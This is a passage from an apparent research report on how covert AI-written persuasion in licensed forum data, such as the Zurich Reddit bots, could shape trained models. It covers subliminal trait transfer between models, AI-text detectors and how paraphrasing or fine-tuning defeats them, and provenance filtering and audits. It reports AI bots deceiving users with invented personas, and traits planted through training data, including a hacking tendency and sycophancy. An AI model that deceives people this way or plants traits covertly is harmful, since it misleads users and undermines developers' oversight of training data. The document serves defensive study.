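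After April 2025, news articles and angry Reddit threads described how an AI had posed as a trauma counsellor to win arguments. Because this coverage was openly about what AIs do, it may have shaped a model's picture of AIs more than the comments themselves did. A developer could also link the posts to AIs by labelling detected ones as AI-written and leaving them in the training data. No one has tested whether such labels would make an assistant imitate the posts or avoid imitating them.

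An assistant can also pick up behaviour from characters who are not AIs. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the helper began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none where users stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

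A model could even learn a preference that no character stated. When the narration hinted through body language that a helper disliked spreadsheets, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. The researchers also found that an assistant adopts more from characters who resemble it, such as helpful people rather than dismissive ones. Many of the Zurich personas were knowledgeable people, such as doctors and lawyers, who gave reasoned replies, so calling them human would not necessarily stop an assistant from adopting their behaviour.

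However, these were small fine-tuning runs on stories of a single type, and in the main experiments the model learned to write a story when a user asked for one. Scattered comments in a pretraining run would probably have a far weaker effect. The same mechanism should work with posts by real doctors and lawyers. AI-written posts might have more influence if their prose sounds more like an assistant's, but the experiments can't show this because AI models wrote all the stories.

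### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a "student" model trained on the output of a "teacher" model acquires a trait from the teacher, even though the output has no apparent connection with that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

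Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, looked for the same effect in ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or contained a word connected with the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model given no such instruction.

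Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison model did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. For owls it was 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. In another test, the teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The effect was about the same, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

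A reader checking these paraphrases for praise of dolphins would have found almost none. Gisler and colleagues could not rule out slight differences in meaning, but a check using a second model found that fewer than 0.5% of the insulting sentences had become milder. They conclude that checking the content is not enough, and that developers may need to record which model produced a text and test that model for unwanted traits.

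The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. Let θ₀ be their shared parameters and θ_T the teacher's parameters after it has acquired the trait. Cloud and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a small training step Δθ on the teacher's output satisfies

Δθ · (θ_T − θ₀) ≥ 0.

The step usually moves the student some way towards the teacher's change, and does not move it away, even if the text is about something else. An instruction to love dolphins changes the teacher's internal activity instead of its parameters, but the effect appears to be similar. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction adds a pattern to the teacher's activity that slightly changes its choice of words, and a student with the same internal structure can best predict those words by reproducing the pattern. Much of the pattern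 is specific to one model, so copying it helps a student with a different structure less.

### Transfer between different models

Gisler and colleagues used a single model as both teacher and student, but prose from one developer's bot will often end up in another developer's model. In later experiments, subliminal learning also occurred between different models, but it was usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number sequences and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison model did.

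| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison model | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with larger models. A Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A second copy of that model, trained on the sequences, named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model trained on them did so in a few percent.

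Prose may carry traits between models better than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that traits passed between model families through ordinary instruction data, and that the strength of the effect depended on the share of affected examples rather than their number. Gisler and colleagues point out that some associations with the trait remained in such data after filtering, so part of the effect may come from the text's meaning. A trait can also pass between models when one model selects existing text to train another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a model given a biased instruction selected preference data that made other models more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree with users).

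Most of these experiments tested a liking for an animal, which is very different from a disposition to manipulate people. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method failed to transmit the attitude that AI is superior to humans, and transmitted even simple preferences in only one of four models. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack could pass from teacher to student in a test where the model acts as an agent, though this depended heavily on the exact set-up. Results can also vary for no obvious reason. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), summaries transmitted a liking for whales almost perfectly but did not transmit a liking for giraffes at all.

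Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it does, but Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model.

A developer that pretrains a new model on the Zurich comments starts from new parameters, so even a new OpenAI model would not start as a copy of GPT-4o, which wrote some of the comments. Further training GPT-4o itself on the forum would be closest to Gisler's experiment. But the comments would still be mixed with far more human text, whereas the students in that experiment trained only on the teacher's paraphrases.

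The paraphrase experiment is more relevant to a developer's own rewriting step than to covert posts. If the model that rewrites the collected text has an unwanted trait and is the same as the model being trained, or closely related to it, the conditions are close to those that Gisler and colleagues tested. The rewriting could then pass the trait to the trained model, even if humans wrote all the original posts.

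### Which explanation best fits a licensed feed

Learning to persuade most closely matches what a forum feed could do, if the developer turns threads into example answers. Posts and replies already have nearly the right form, and Chang and colleagues' experiment used only about a thousand arguments. The match is much weaker if the posts appear only in pretraining.

A model might also learn from the posts what AIs are like. Tice and colleagues tested this kind of learning in pretraining, where most forum text probably goes, but their text openly described AIs and made up about 1% of the data. Undisclosed posts contain no such description, and the Zurich comments' share of a ten-trillion-token run would be about 190,000 times smaller.

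Subliminal learning is the poorest match, because its strongest results require a student that starts as the same model as the teacher and trains on little except the teacher's text. It is also the only one of the three for which AI authorship itself matters. A model would learn just as much about persuasion from the same comment written by a human, and the effect on its picture of AIs depends on whether the text says that an AI was involved.

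A buyer who removed every AI-written post would therefore not stop a model from learning to argue with its users. The model would still learn this from the human replies in r/changemyview, which outnumber the AI-written posts by hundreds to one. Removing AI-written posts could reduce subliminal learning, but removing a bot's harmless cooking advice would matter as much as removing its arguments about rent control.

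## Detecting AI-written persuasion in a data feed

The best AI-text detectors now make very few mistakes on long, unedited passages. A buyer could run one over ten million forum posts to flag those that an AI probably wrote. Most of the flagged posts might still be harmless, and the detector would miss some of the covert persuasion.

### Authorship, intent and coordination

A detector estimates only whether an AI wrote the words, so it may give the same score to covert persuasion, such as the fake building inspector's comment against rent control, and to AI-written posts that aren't covert persuasion. For example, someone may draft a comment in Korean and ask a chatbot to put it into English, but the opinion is still their own. Someone else may paste a chatbot's pancake recipe into a cooking forum.

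A language model can pick out posts that argue for something, but every direct reply in r/changemyview has to argue, so this method would select much of the forum. The Zurich comments deceived people through invented biographies, and a single comment rarely contains evidence that its biography is false.

Detecting coordination, in which one operator posts through many accounts, requires yet another kind of evidence. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) discusses astroturfing, which means faking broad support for a product or policy. Astroturfing posts can mislead readers about how many people hold a view without stating anything false, so fact-checking doesn't expose them. An agency can also hire human copywriters to write the posts, which an AI-text detector would correctly label as human-written.

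Finding covert AI persuasion therefore takes a text detector, a judgement about what the posts argue, and a comparison of the accounts behind them.

### How detectors work

Some detectors rely on probability. They run the text through an open language model and calculate how predictable its words are:

S = (1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where T is the number of tokens. This is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed, divided by the length of the text. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so a high score points to AI. People who write in simple, conventional sentences also score high, which explains many false positives. Newer versions correct for this in part. Fast-DetectGPT compares the score with those of alternative wordings, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two models.

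Trained classifiers learn to detect AI writing from labelled examples. Pangram, a commercial detector, trains on human texts paired with closely matched AI texts, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Matching the pairs stops the classifier from relying on differences in topic. A buyer can also ask a general-purpose model whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This used to work badly but now works about as well as Pangram.

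A watermark has to be added while the AI is writing. In a common scheme, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token, and the model favours the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green tokens, give or take seven. A text with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that checking for such a watermark identified 99.3% of AI-written news passages at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 9.7% after another model had repeatedly paraphrased them. They also point out that every major model would need a watermark, since a propagandist can choose a model without one. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a missing watermark who wrote a post.

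### Results on long, unedited text

Three recent studies tested commercial detectors on text of known origin. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. It also had AI models imitate particular authors after reading five samples of their work. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 36,427 documents from public benchmarks, averaging about 750 words.

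| Test | Detector | Human text flagged as AI | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range over six genres | Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| | GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| | Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompts | Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | Pangram | – | 10% |
| | GPTZero | – | 11% |
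| | Originality.ai | – | 18% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon, asked directly | 0.01% | 3% |

The 2025 figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cut-off separately for each genre, using the same passages they tested it on. One of the twelve people who wrote the Desai study works at Pangram, but other evidence supports Pangram's low false-positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 control pages that the study treats as human-written.

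A perfect score on a small sample is limited evidence that a detector will produce few false positives on a large data feed. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150,000 of ten million human-written posts.

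Good detectors can also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled, and the two detectors disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero labelled it human-written.

### Short, edited and imitated text

Forum posts are often much shorter than the texts in these tests. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human text, depending on the genre, and missed up to 7% of AI-written reviews and blog posts. GPTZero missed up to 20%. Researchers who need reliable results often exclude short posts. For *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli collected 38.1 million Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024 and analysed only the 9.0 million with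 at least 250 tokens. A buyer who used the same cutoff would leave about three-quarters of such comments unchecked.

Detection rates for edited text depend partly on how much AI editing counts as AI writing. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose, the best closed models in the Desai study detected the AI's part in 77% to 81% of cases. But the benchmarks count a text as AI prose even if the AI changed only 2% of its words, whereas Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only after heavier editing. The lightest edits matter little to a buyer looking for covert persuasion.

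Some detectors often mistake non-native writers' English for AI-written text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and one simple probability score flagged all. Professional human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate to 32% but lowered another detector's from 17% to 8%. The study included no native writers for comparison and no commercial detectors, so it doesn't show whether Pangram has this bias.

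Detectors miss more AI-written text in languages other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 found 71% of the AI-written texts in a non-English benchmark, and an open detector found 36%.

Error rates can also differ greatly between kinds of text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested a detector that OpenAI had built for its old GPT-2 model on 59,947 Reddit posts, and the detector flagged 1.7% of them. The rate was slightly higher for writers who were probably autistic (1.9%) than for others (1.5%). A detector of the same type, at the same cut-off, flagged 95% of the human passages in the Jabarian and Imas test. A buyer therefore can't assume that a published false-positive rate applies to a forum feed.

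Detectors lost the most accuracy on text from models that had learned a platform's style. Dawkins and colleagues had GPT-4o write tweets on eleven contested subjects, including abortion and Brexit, and mixed them with human ones. GPTZero classified 94.5% correctly. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 unrelated tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61% to 54%, which is consistent with the fact that no user raised the concern that an AI wrote the Zurich comments.

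The community-aligned comments in the Zurich experiment also came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. They may be the hardest of the set to detect, but no one seems to have tested this. Tweets are shorter than most r/changemyview replies, and detectors have improved since 2025. But Epoch AI's newer test covered only imitation by prompting, so it doesn't show whether current detectors can recognise text from fine-tuned models.

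### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly wrong flags when its target is rare. If π is the share of posts that a buyer is looking for, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a detector screens ten million posts, flagging 80% of its target posts (s) and 1% of the others (f). If the target is AI-written posts and they make up 3% of the total, it flags 240,000 of the 300,000 AI-written posts and 97,000 human-written ones, so 71% of its flags are correct. If the target makes up only 0.1% of posts, it flags 8,000 target posts and 99,900 others, so only 7% of its flags are correct. The 3% figure is plausible for Reddit, since an earlier study cited by La Cava and colleagues estimated that AIs wrote about 2.5% of posts between 2022 and mid-2024.

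The 7% figure is too optimistic for covert persuasion if other AI-written posts are common, because the detector also flags those, such as translated comments and pasted recipes. In the table, covert AI persuasion always makes up 0.1% of the ten million posts, and the detector catches 80% of all AI-written text.

| False-positive rate | AI-written share of posts | Total flags | Flags that are AI-written | Flags that are covert persuasion |
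|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 107,900 | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 3% | 337,000 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 8,999 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 240,970 | 99.6% | 3.3% |

When 3% of posts are AI-written, cutting an AI-text detector's false-positive rate by a factor of 100 raises the share of flags that are covert persuasion only from 2.4% to 3.3%. Nearly all the other flags are then on AI-written posts that aren't covert persuasion. A better detector can't remove those flags, so the buyer needs evidence about intent or coordination.

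Unreliable flags can still give a useful estimate of how much AI text a feed holds. The buyer first runs the detector on posts from the same forums before 2020, when hardly anyone was using AI to write them. Nearly every flag on those posts is an error, so they provide a value for f. If the detector then flags a share F of recent posts, the AI-written share is about

(F − f) / (s − f).

In the first example F is 3.37%, which gives (3.37 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 3%. The method fails when AI text is very rare. At a true share of 0.1%, F is 1.08%, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in f would hide the AI text. The estimate also assumes that people's writing hasn't changed, but some people may have picked up writing habits from chatbots.

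A sample is enough for this estimate and costs far less than checking everything. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram's list price is five cents per 100 words, so checking ten million comments of 225 words each would cost about $1.1 million.

### The limit for a single text

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can do. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The limit is

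AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

TV is the total variation distance between AI and human text. For any set of texts E, compare the probability that an AI text belongs to E with the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference that any choice of E can produce:

TV = max over E of |P_AI(E) − P_human(E)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between AI-written and human-written posts is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If 70% of AI posts and 40% of human posts contain certain phrases, TV is at least 0.3.

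The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI text it catches can exceed the share of human text it flags by at most TV. Averaging the best possible detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. With a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A detector can catch 80% of AI posts with 1% false positives, as in the example above, only if TV is at least 0.79.

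Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would get harder because better models write more like people, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. They supported this with simulated text and with estimates for GPT-2 models of increasing size. The prediction has not come true for the ordinary style of today's chatbots. A detector that catches 97% of AI text and flags 0.01% of human text shows that TV is at least about 0.97 for the benchmark texts it was tested on.

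The theorem is more relevant to operators who train a model to write like a forum's users. Even then, a commercial tool may miss detectable differences. Dawkins and colleagues trained a classifier on output from the same fine-tuned GPT-4o that GPTZero had failed to detect, and it was right 71.6% of the time on an even mix of human and AI tweets. That implies a TV of at least 2 × 0.716 − 1 = 0.43, so GPTZero had performed well below the theoretical limit. But the classifier needed examples from the exact model, which a buyer rarely has. Examples from closely related models worked less well.

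### Judging whole accounts

The limit applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine many texts from one source, and gave a Twitter account as their example. As the number of texts n grows, the total variation distance between a collection of n AI texts and a collection of n human ones approaches 1 exponentially fast. If a single text has a distance of δ, the number needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

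(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

Halving the difference between AI and human text quadruples the number of posts needed to tell them apart. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 60% of a bot's posts and 50% of a person's. In 25 posts, the expected counts are 15 and 12.5, but a count often varies by 2 or 3 by chance. In 400 posts, the expected counts are 240 and 200, and chance variation is typically about 10, so the two are easy to tell apart.

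This simple version of the argument assumes that an account's posts are independent and all come from the same kind of author, but neither is quite true of real accounts. A person whose style triggers a detector once will probably trigger it again, so collecting more of their posts makes the false positive look more certain.

Tests on real bots nevertheless show a large gain from averaging scores across an account's messages. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had AI models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users and trained classifiers to recognise the imitations. On a separate collection of AI-run Twitter accounts, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.72 for single messages. Averaging its scores for each account raised the AUROC to 0.99, and 20 messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97. These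 bots were relatively easy to detect because their own messages had revealed that they were AI-run and they used older models.

The 13 surviving Zurich accounts wrote about 90 to 140 posts each during the experiment, several times the 20 that were enough in this test. A buyer whose feed included account names would have had plenty of text to judge each account.

The false-positive rate depends on how the buyer combines the scores. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false positives rose when applicants were judged by several essays instead of one. If errors are independent and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written posts, 63% of human users with 100 posts would have at least one flag, but only about 0.3% would have five or more.

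Counting flags also helps with accounts that post only some AI text. La Cava and colleagues found that Reddit users who posted AI-written comments did so in about 10% to 40% of their comments. Averaging over the whole account would weaken the signal, but a detector with 80% sensitivity would raise about 17 flags on an account with 20 AI-written posts among 100. La Cava and colleagues also attribute all the AI text they found to about 2% of active users, so a buyer may have few accounts to examine closely.

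A flagged account may belong to someone who uses a chatbot to correct their English. An operator can also spread a campaign over many cheap new accounts, each with too few posts to judge. Addressing both problems requires evidence about how accounts behave.

### Evidence from account behaviour

Older bot detectors looked for high posting rates, regular hours and unusual patterns of connection between accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues consider these signs ineffective on their own against sophisticated AI-run accounts, but expect them to help when combined with text scores. The Zurich accounts posted too rarely to stand out in a busy forum.

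Timing could still have helped detect the Zurich system, which usually replied about 15 minutes after a new post appeared. Many people sometimes reply that quickly, but few do so almost every time for months. A buyer can measure these delays if the feed includes the time of each post.

Contradictory biographical details can also be evidence of covert persuasion. An operator who invents whatever identity suits the argument will tend to contradict earlier posts, for example by using the same account to pose as a retired building inspector in March and a 24-year-old nurse in May. A language model can list the biographical details in an account's posts and look for conflicts. This works best on an account's whole history, but a buyer who licenses only a few forums will see only part of it. Some contradictions will come from jokes, shared accounts or ordinary lies.

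Writing style may also help to link accounts, at some risk to privacy. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, given one comment and no other help, identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify any accounts that were new to the forum, so the method would not identify newly bought accounts. Models can often name the developer of the AI that wrote a text, which could matter for subliminal learning.

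The best evidence that one operator runs several supposedly unrelated accounts is usually technical, such as a shared network address, device or posting software, but data buyers rarely receive this information.

| Evidence | What it can suggest | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the posts | AI writing, the same argument from many accounts | Platform and buyer |
| Account names and posting times | Many AI-written posts by one account, unusual delays, sudden bursts | Platform, and the buyer if the feed includes them |
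| An account's posts in other forums | Contradictory biographies | Platform, and sometimes the buyer |
| Network addresses, devices and posting software | One operator behind several accounts | Platform |

Trokhymovych and colleagues note that platforms are making account data harder for outsiders to obtain. If the contract provides for it, a platform could check a buyer's list of suspicious accounts for shared devices and addresses, then report only which accounts appear to belong together, without handing over personal details.

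## Filtering by origin and checking the trained model

A developer can also filter posts by their provenance (the account, date, posting route and moderation history) instead of their wording. This can exclude a bot's comment that no text detector would flag. Draganov and colleagues found that some planted preferences survive content filters, and recommend combining provenance checks with audits of the trained model.

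### Rules based on a post's record

The simplest rule is a cut-off date, such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Training only on earlier posts excludes every Zurich comment and almost all other covert AI persuasion. It also excludes four years of genuine discussion, including everything users wrote about newer laws, products and events. Those subjects have the least other text to outweigh planted posts, so the cut-off gives the most protection on the same subjects where it loses the most useful discussion. The developer should check when each post was last edited, because Reddit lets users rewrite old comments. A cut-off does not remove campaigns that people wrote by hand, such as the Russian ones that Reddit found in 2018 and 2019.

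Another rule admits only long-standing or verified accounts. Age alone is weak protection, because 13 accounts registered in 2022 would cost about $7 at the prices Novaknown collected. The Zurich accounts would probably have passed verification, and a reputation threshold would have favoured them. A long record of posting in the same forum before 2022 is probably harder to fake. All these versions of the rule exclude newcomers and people who open a separate account to ask about an illness or a debt.

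Developers can filter by posting route, excluding posts that arrived through automated software. This discards little that they want, because accounts that openly carry Reddit's "[App]" label rarely contribute useful conversation. But it also catches little covert persuasion, since an operator can paste AI-written text into an ordinary browser.

Waiting before training on new posts gives moderators time to act first, though it doesn't help if nobody discovers the campaign. A two-week delay would have kept out the 21 Zurich accounts that Reddit shadow-banned, if the feed dropped such accounts. The other 13 stayed active until the researchers confessed. Catching their last comments would have taken a delay of about six weeks, and catching all of them nearly six months. The delay need not hold up delivery, because the developer can take posts at once and check their status again just before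 a training run begins.

The same check lets a developer drop posts that the platform has since taken down. But moderators also remove posts for being rude, repetitive or off topic, and some moderators favour one side. If the moderators of a tenants' forum delete landlords' arguments, a developer that drops every removed post copies their bias into its data. The developer should filter by the reason for removal instead. It should also check the replies to removed posts, because people quote the comments they answer, and someone a bot persuaded may repeat its argument in their own words.

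Lastly, a developer can keep posts on contested topics but give them less weight by multiplying each post's loss by a number w. A post with w = 0.1 changes the model about a tenth as much. This helps only if some of the other text on the topic comes from outside the feed. In the earlier example, there were 10,000 evenly divided passages on rent control and 1,783 planted ones, and a model that reproduced the balance would favour the planted side 57.6% of the time. If 8,000 of the clean passages come from outside the feed, giving the feed a weight of 0.1 lowers the figure to 51.1%. If all of them come from the feed, the figure stays at 57.6%, because the weight reduces the influence of honest and planted posts equally.

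Apparently no one has published a test of whether any of these rules changes a trained model's stances. Ordinary quality filtering is not a substitute. Ceron and colleagues found that pretraining datasets with different filters still leaned the same way on all eight policy issues they studied, though more strongly in some datasets than others on issues such as economic policy.

### Defences for crawled pages

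Graf and colleagues propose three defences for developers that use web crawls, but they did not test any of them, and nobody else seems to have either.

- **Separate treatment of comments.** The extraction program would either strip comments from a page or put them through their own filters, so a good article could no longer carry a planted comment through. In a forum feed the comments are the product, so stripping them makes no sense, but the developer can score each one separately.
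- **Provenance-aware weighting.** The developer would flag pages where anyone can comment without an account, or give them less weight. By the team's counts, these are roughly 0.8% of crawled pages, so the loss of text would be small. The rule would not affect Reddit, where users need an account to post.
- **Comparison of successive crawls.** The developer would treat a page as riskier if new user comments appeared on it between two crawls. This could expose a burst of comments under a ten-year-old blog post, but an active forum thread changes all the time. With a licensed feed, it may be more useful to look for posts that have disappeared since the last delivery.

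Graf and colleagues also suggest that site owners require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. These measures would have done little to stop the surviving Zurich bots, which had accounts, posted about once a day each, and wrote a new argument every time.

### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde filtered by origin when it built an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). The team first removed web domains on public and custom blocklists, including domains that EU authorities had banned for spreading propaganda or disinformation. They still found Russian text with strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian messages in the remaining data.

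They then used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, to sort the Russian documents by topic into 200 clusters. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, removing about 5% of the Russian documents.

This filter ignores which side a document takes. It removes an independent journalist's report on the war along with a state broadcaster's, and a gay Russian's account of their own life along with an attack on gay people. It can also make the remaining text more one-sided. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents about the war, divided evenly between two sides, and another 100 that are all slanted toward one side. That side has 54.5% of the total. If the filter removes 950 of the balanced documents but only 80 of the slanted ones, because some of those appear in threads about football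 or food prices, that side's share rises to 64%.

The topic filter also covered only Russian. Propaganda translated into Latvian, German or English, which the Pravda network publishes, would have been caught only if it came from a blocked domain. Blocklists also miss copies on other sites. Only 12% of the Chinese web documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated text came from known government or news sites, so blocking every one of those sites would have removed about 370,000 of the matches and left 2.7 million. The share may differ for Russian, but copying works the same way.

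Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated the model on grammar, reading comprehension, school-type exams and linguistic errors. Those results can't show whether the filtering changed what the model writes about Ukraine.

Blocking domains can also discard a lot of training data in smaller languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the pages in the FineWeb collection to a database that rates how much governments control state media outlets. The last column of the table is the product of their figures, and it shows the share of all pages that a developer would lose by dropping state-controlled outlets.

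| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

In one collection, only 0.2% of Chinese pages came from state media outlets. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of Chinese documents in another collection to state-coordinated text. The collections and definitions differ, but the gap again suggests that most state-coordinated text appears outside state media sites.

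Labels of origin also change. In 2025 the database's editors reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. A filter using the new label would drop about nine million English pages that it would have kept under the old label. The mix of pages also shifts when outlets withdraw. Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and the last sharp rise occurred mainly because independent outlets opted out of web crawls. These figures use the 2025 labels for every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. A developer should therefore check the balance of the pages a filter leaves, as well as what it removes.

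### Training with and without the source

Since no filter catches everything, the developer still needs to check the model. The most direct way is to train small models that differ only in the suspect data. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), researchers used this design, training copies of the same base models on 52,304 political articles, either from Wikipedia or from the matching entries in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopaedia. The topics and training settings were the same, so the main difference was the source.

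For a licensed feed, three versions of the training data would be useful:

- the full feed;
- the feed with other posts from the same forums and months in place of the suspect ones;
- no feed, with ordinary web text in its place.

Comparing a model trained on the full feed with one trained on the cleaned feed gives an estimate of the suspect posts' effect. A third model, trained without the feed, can be compared with the first to estimate the effect of the whole feed, including the opinions of its human users.

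Small runs are affordable for a company that trains large models. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters, and training it on about 52 billion tokens took roughly nine hours on four server nodes with Nvidia H100 chips. In a run of that size, keeping the Zurich comments at the share they would have in a ten-trillion-token run means including only about nine of them. Including all 1,783 would make them 0.001% of the tokens, nearly 200 times that share. The developer should test both. A shift that appears only with all the comments included may disappear in a larger run, but finding no shift even with all of them is fairly reassuring.

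Small runs can also mislead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. At one learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, the original version gave the better model. A slightly higher rate reversed the result. They explain this with an approximation of how one step on a training text changes the loss on a test text:

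Δ ≈ −η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

Here η is the learning rate, g and v are the gradients of the training and test losses (the directions in which each loss rises fastest), and H describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term measures whether learning the training text also helps with the test text. The second term grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and reverse a comparison.

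Wang and colleagues found that training small models at very low learning rates ranked 23 datasets in almost the same order as training carefully tuned billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.95. But they measured prediction loss and benchmark performance, so the result may not hold for a model's stance. A model that changes very little during training may also show little change in stance, so an auditor should use several learning rates and check that the stance shifts in the same direction at each.

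All versions should then go through identical post-training, and the auditor should question them before and after it. Comparing their answers from before post-training is the better test of what the posts did, but their answers from after it are closer to what users will encounter.

Testing a model before and after post-training can give very different results. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven pairs of base and post-trained models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model showed no significant preference about China, while the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Someone who tested only the post-trained version might have blamed this preference on its Chinese web data. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings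 that a forced choice does not reveal. The OLMo base model also already leaned in the same direction as its training data.

### How many questions the test needs

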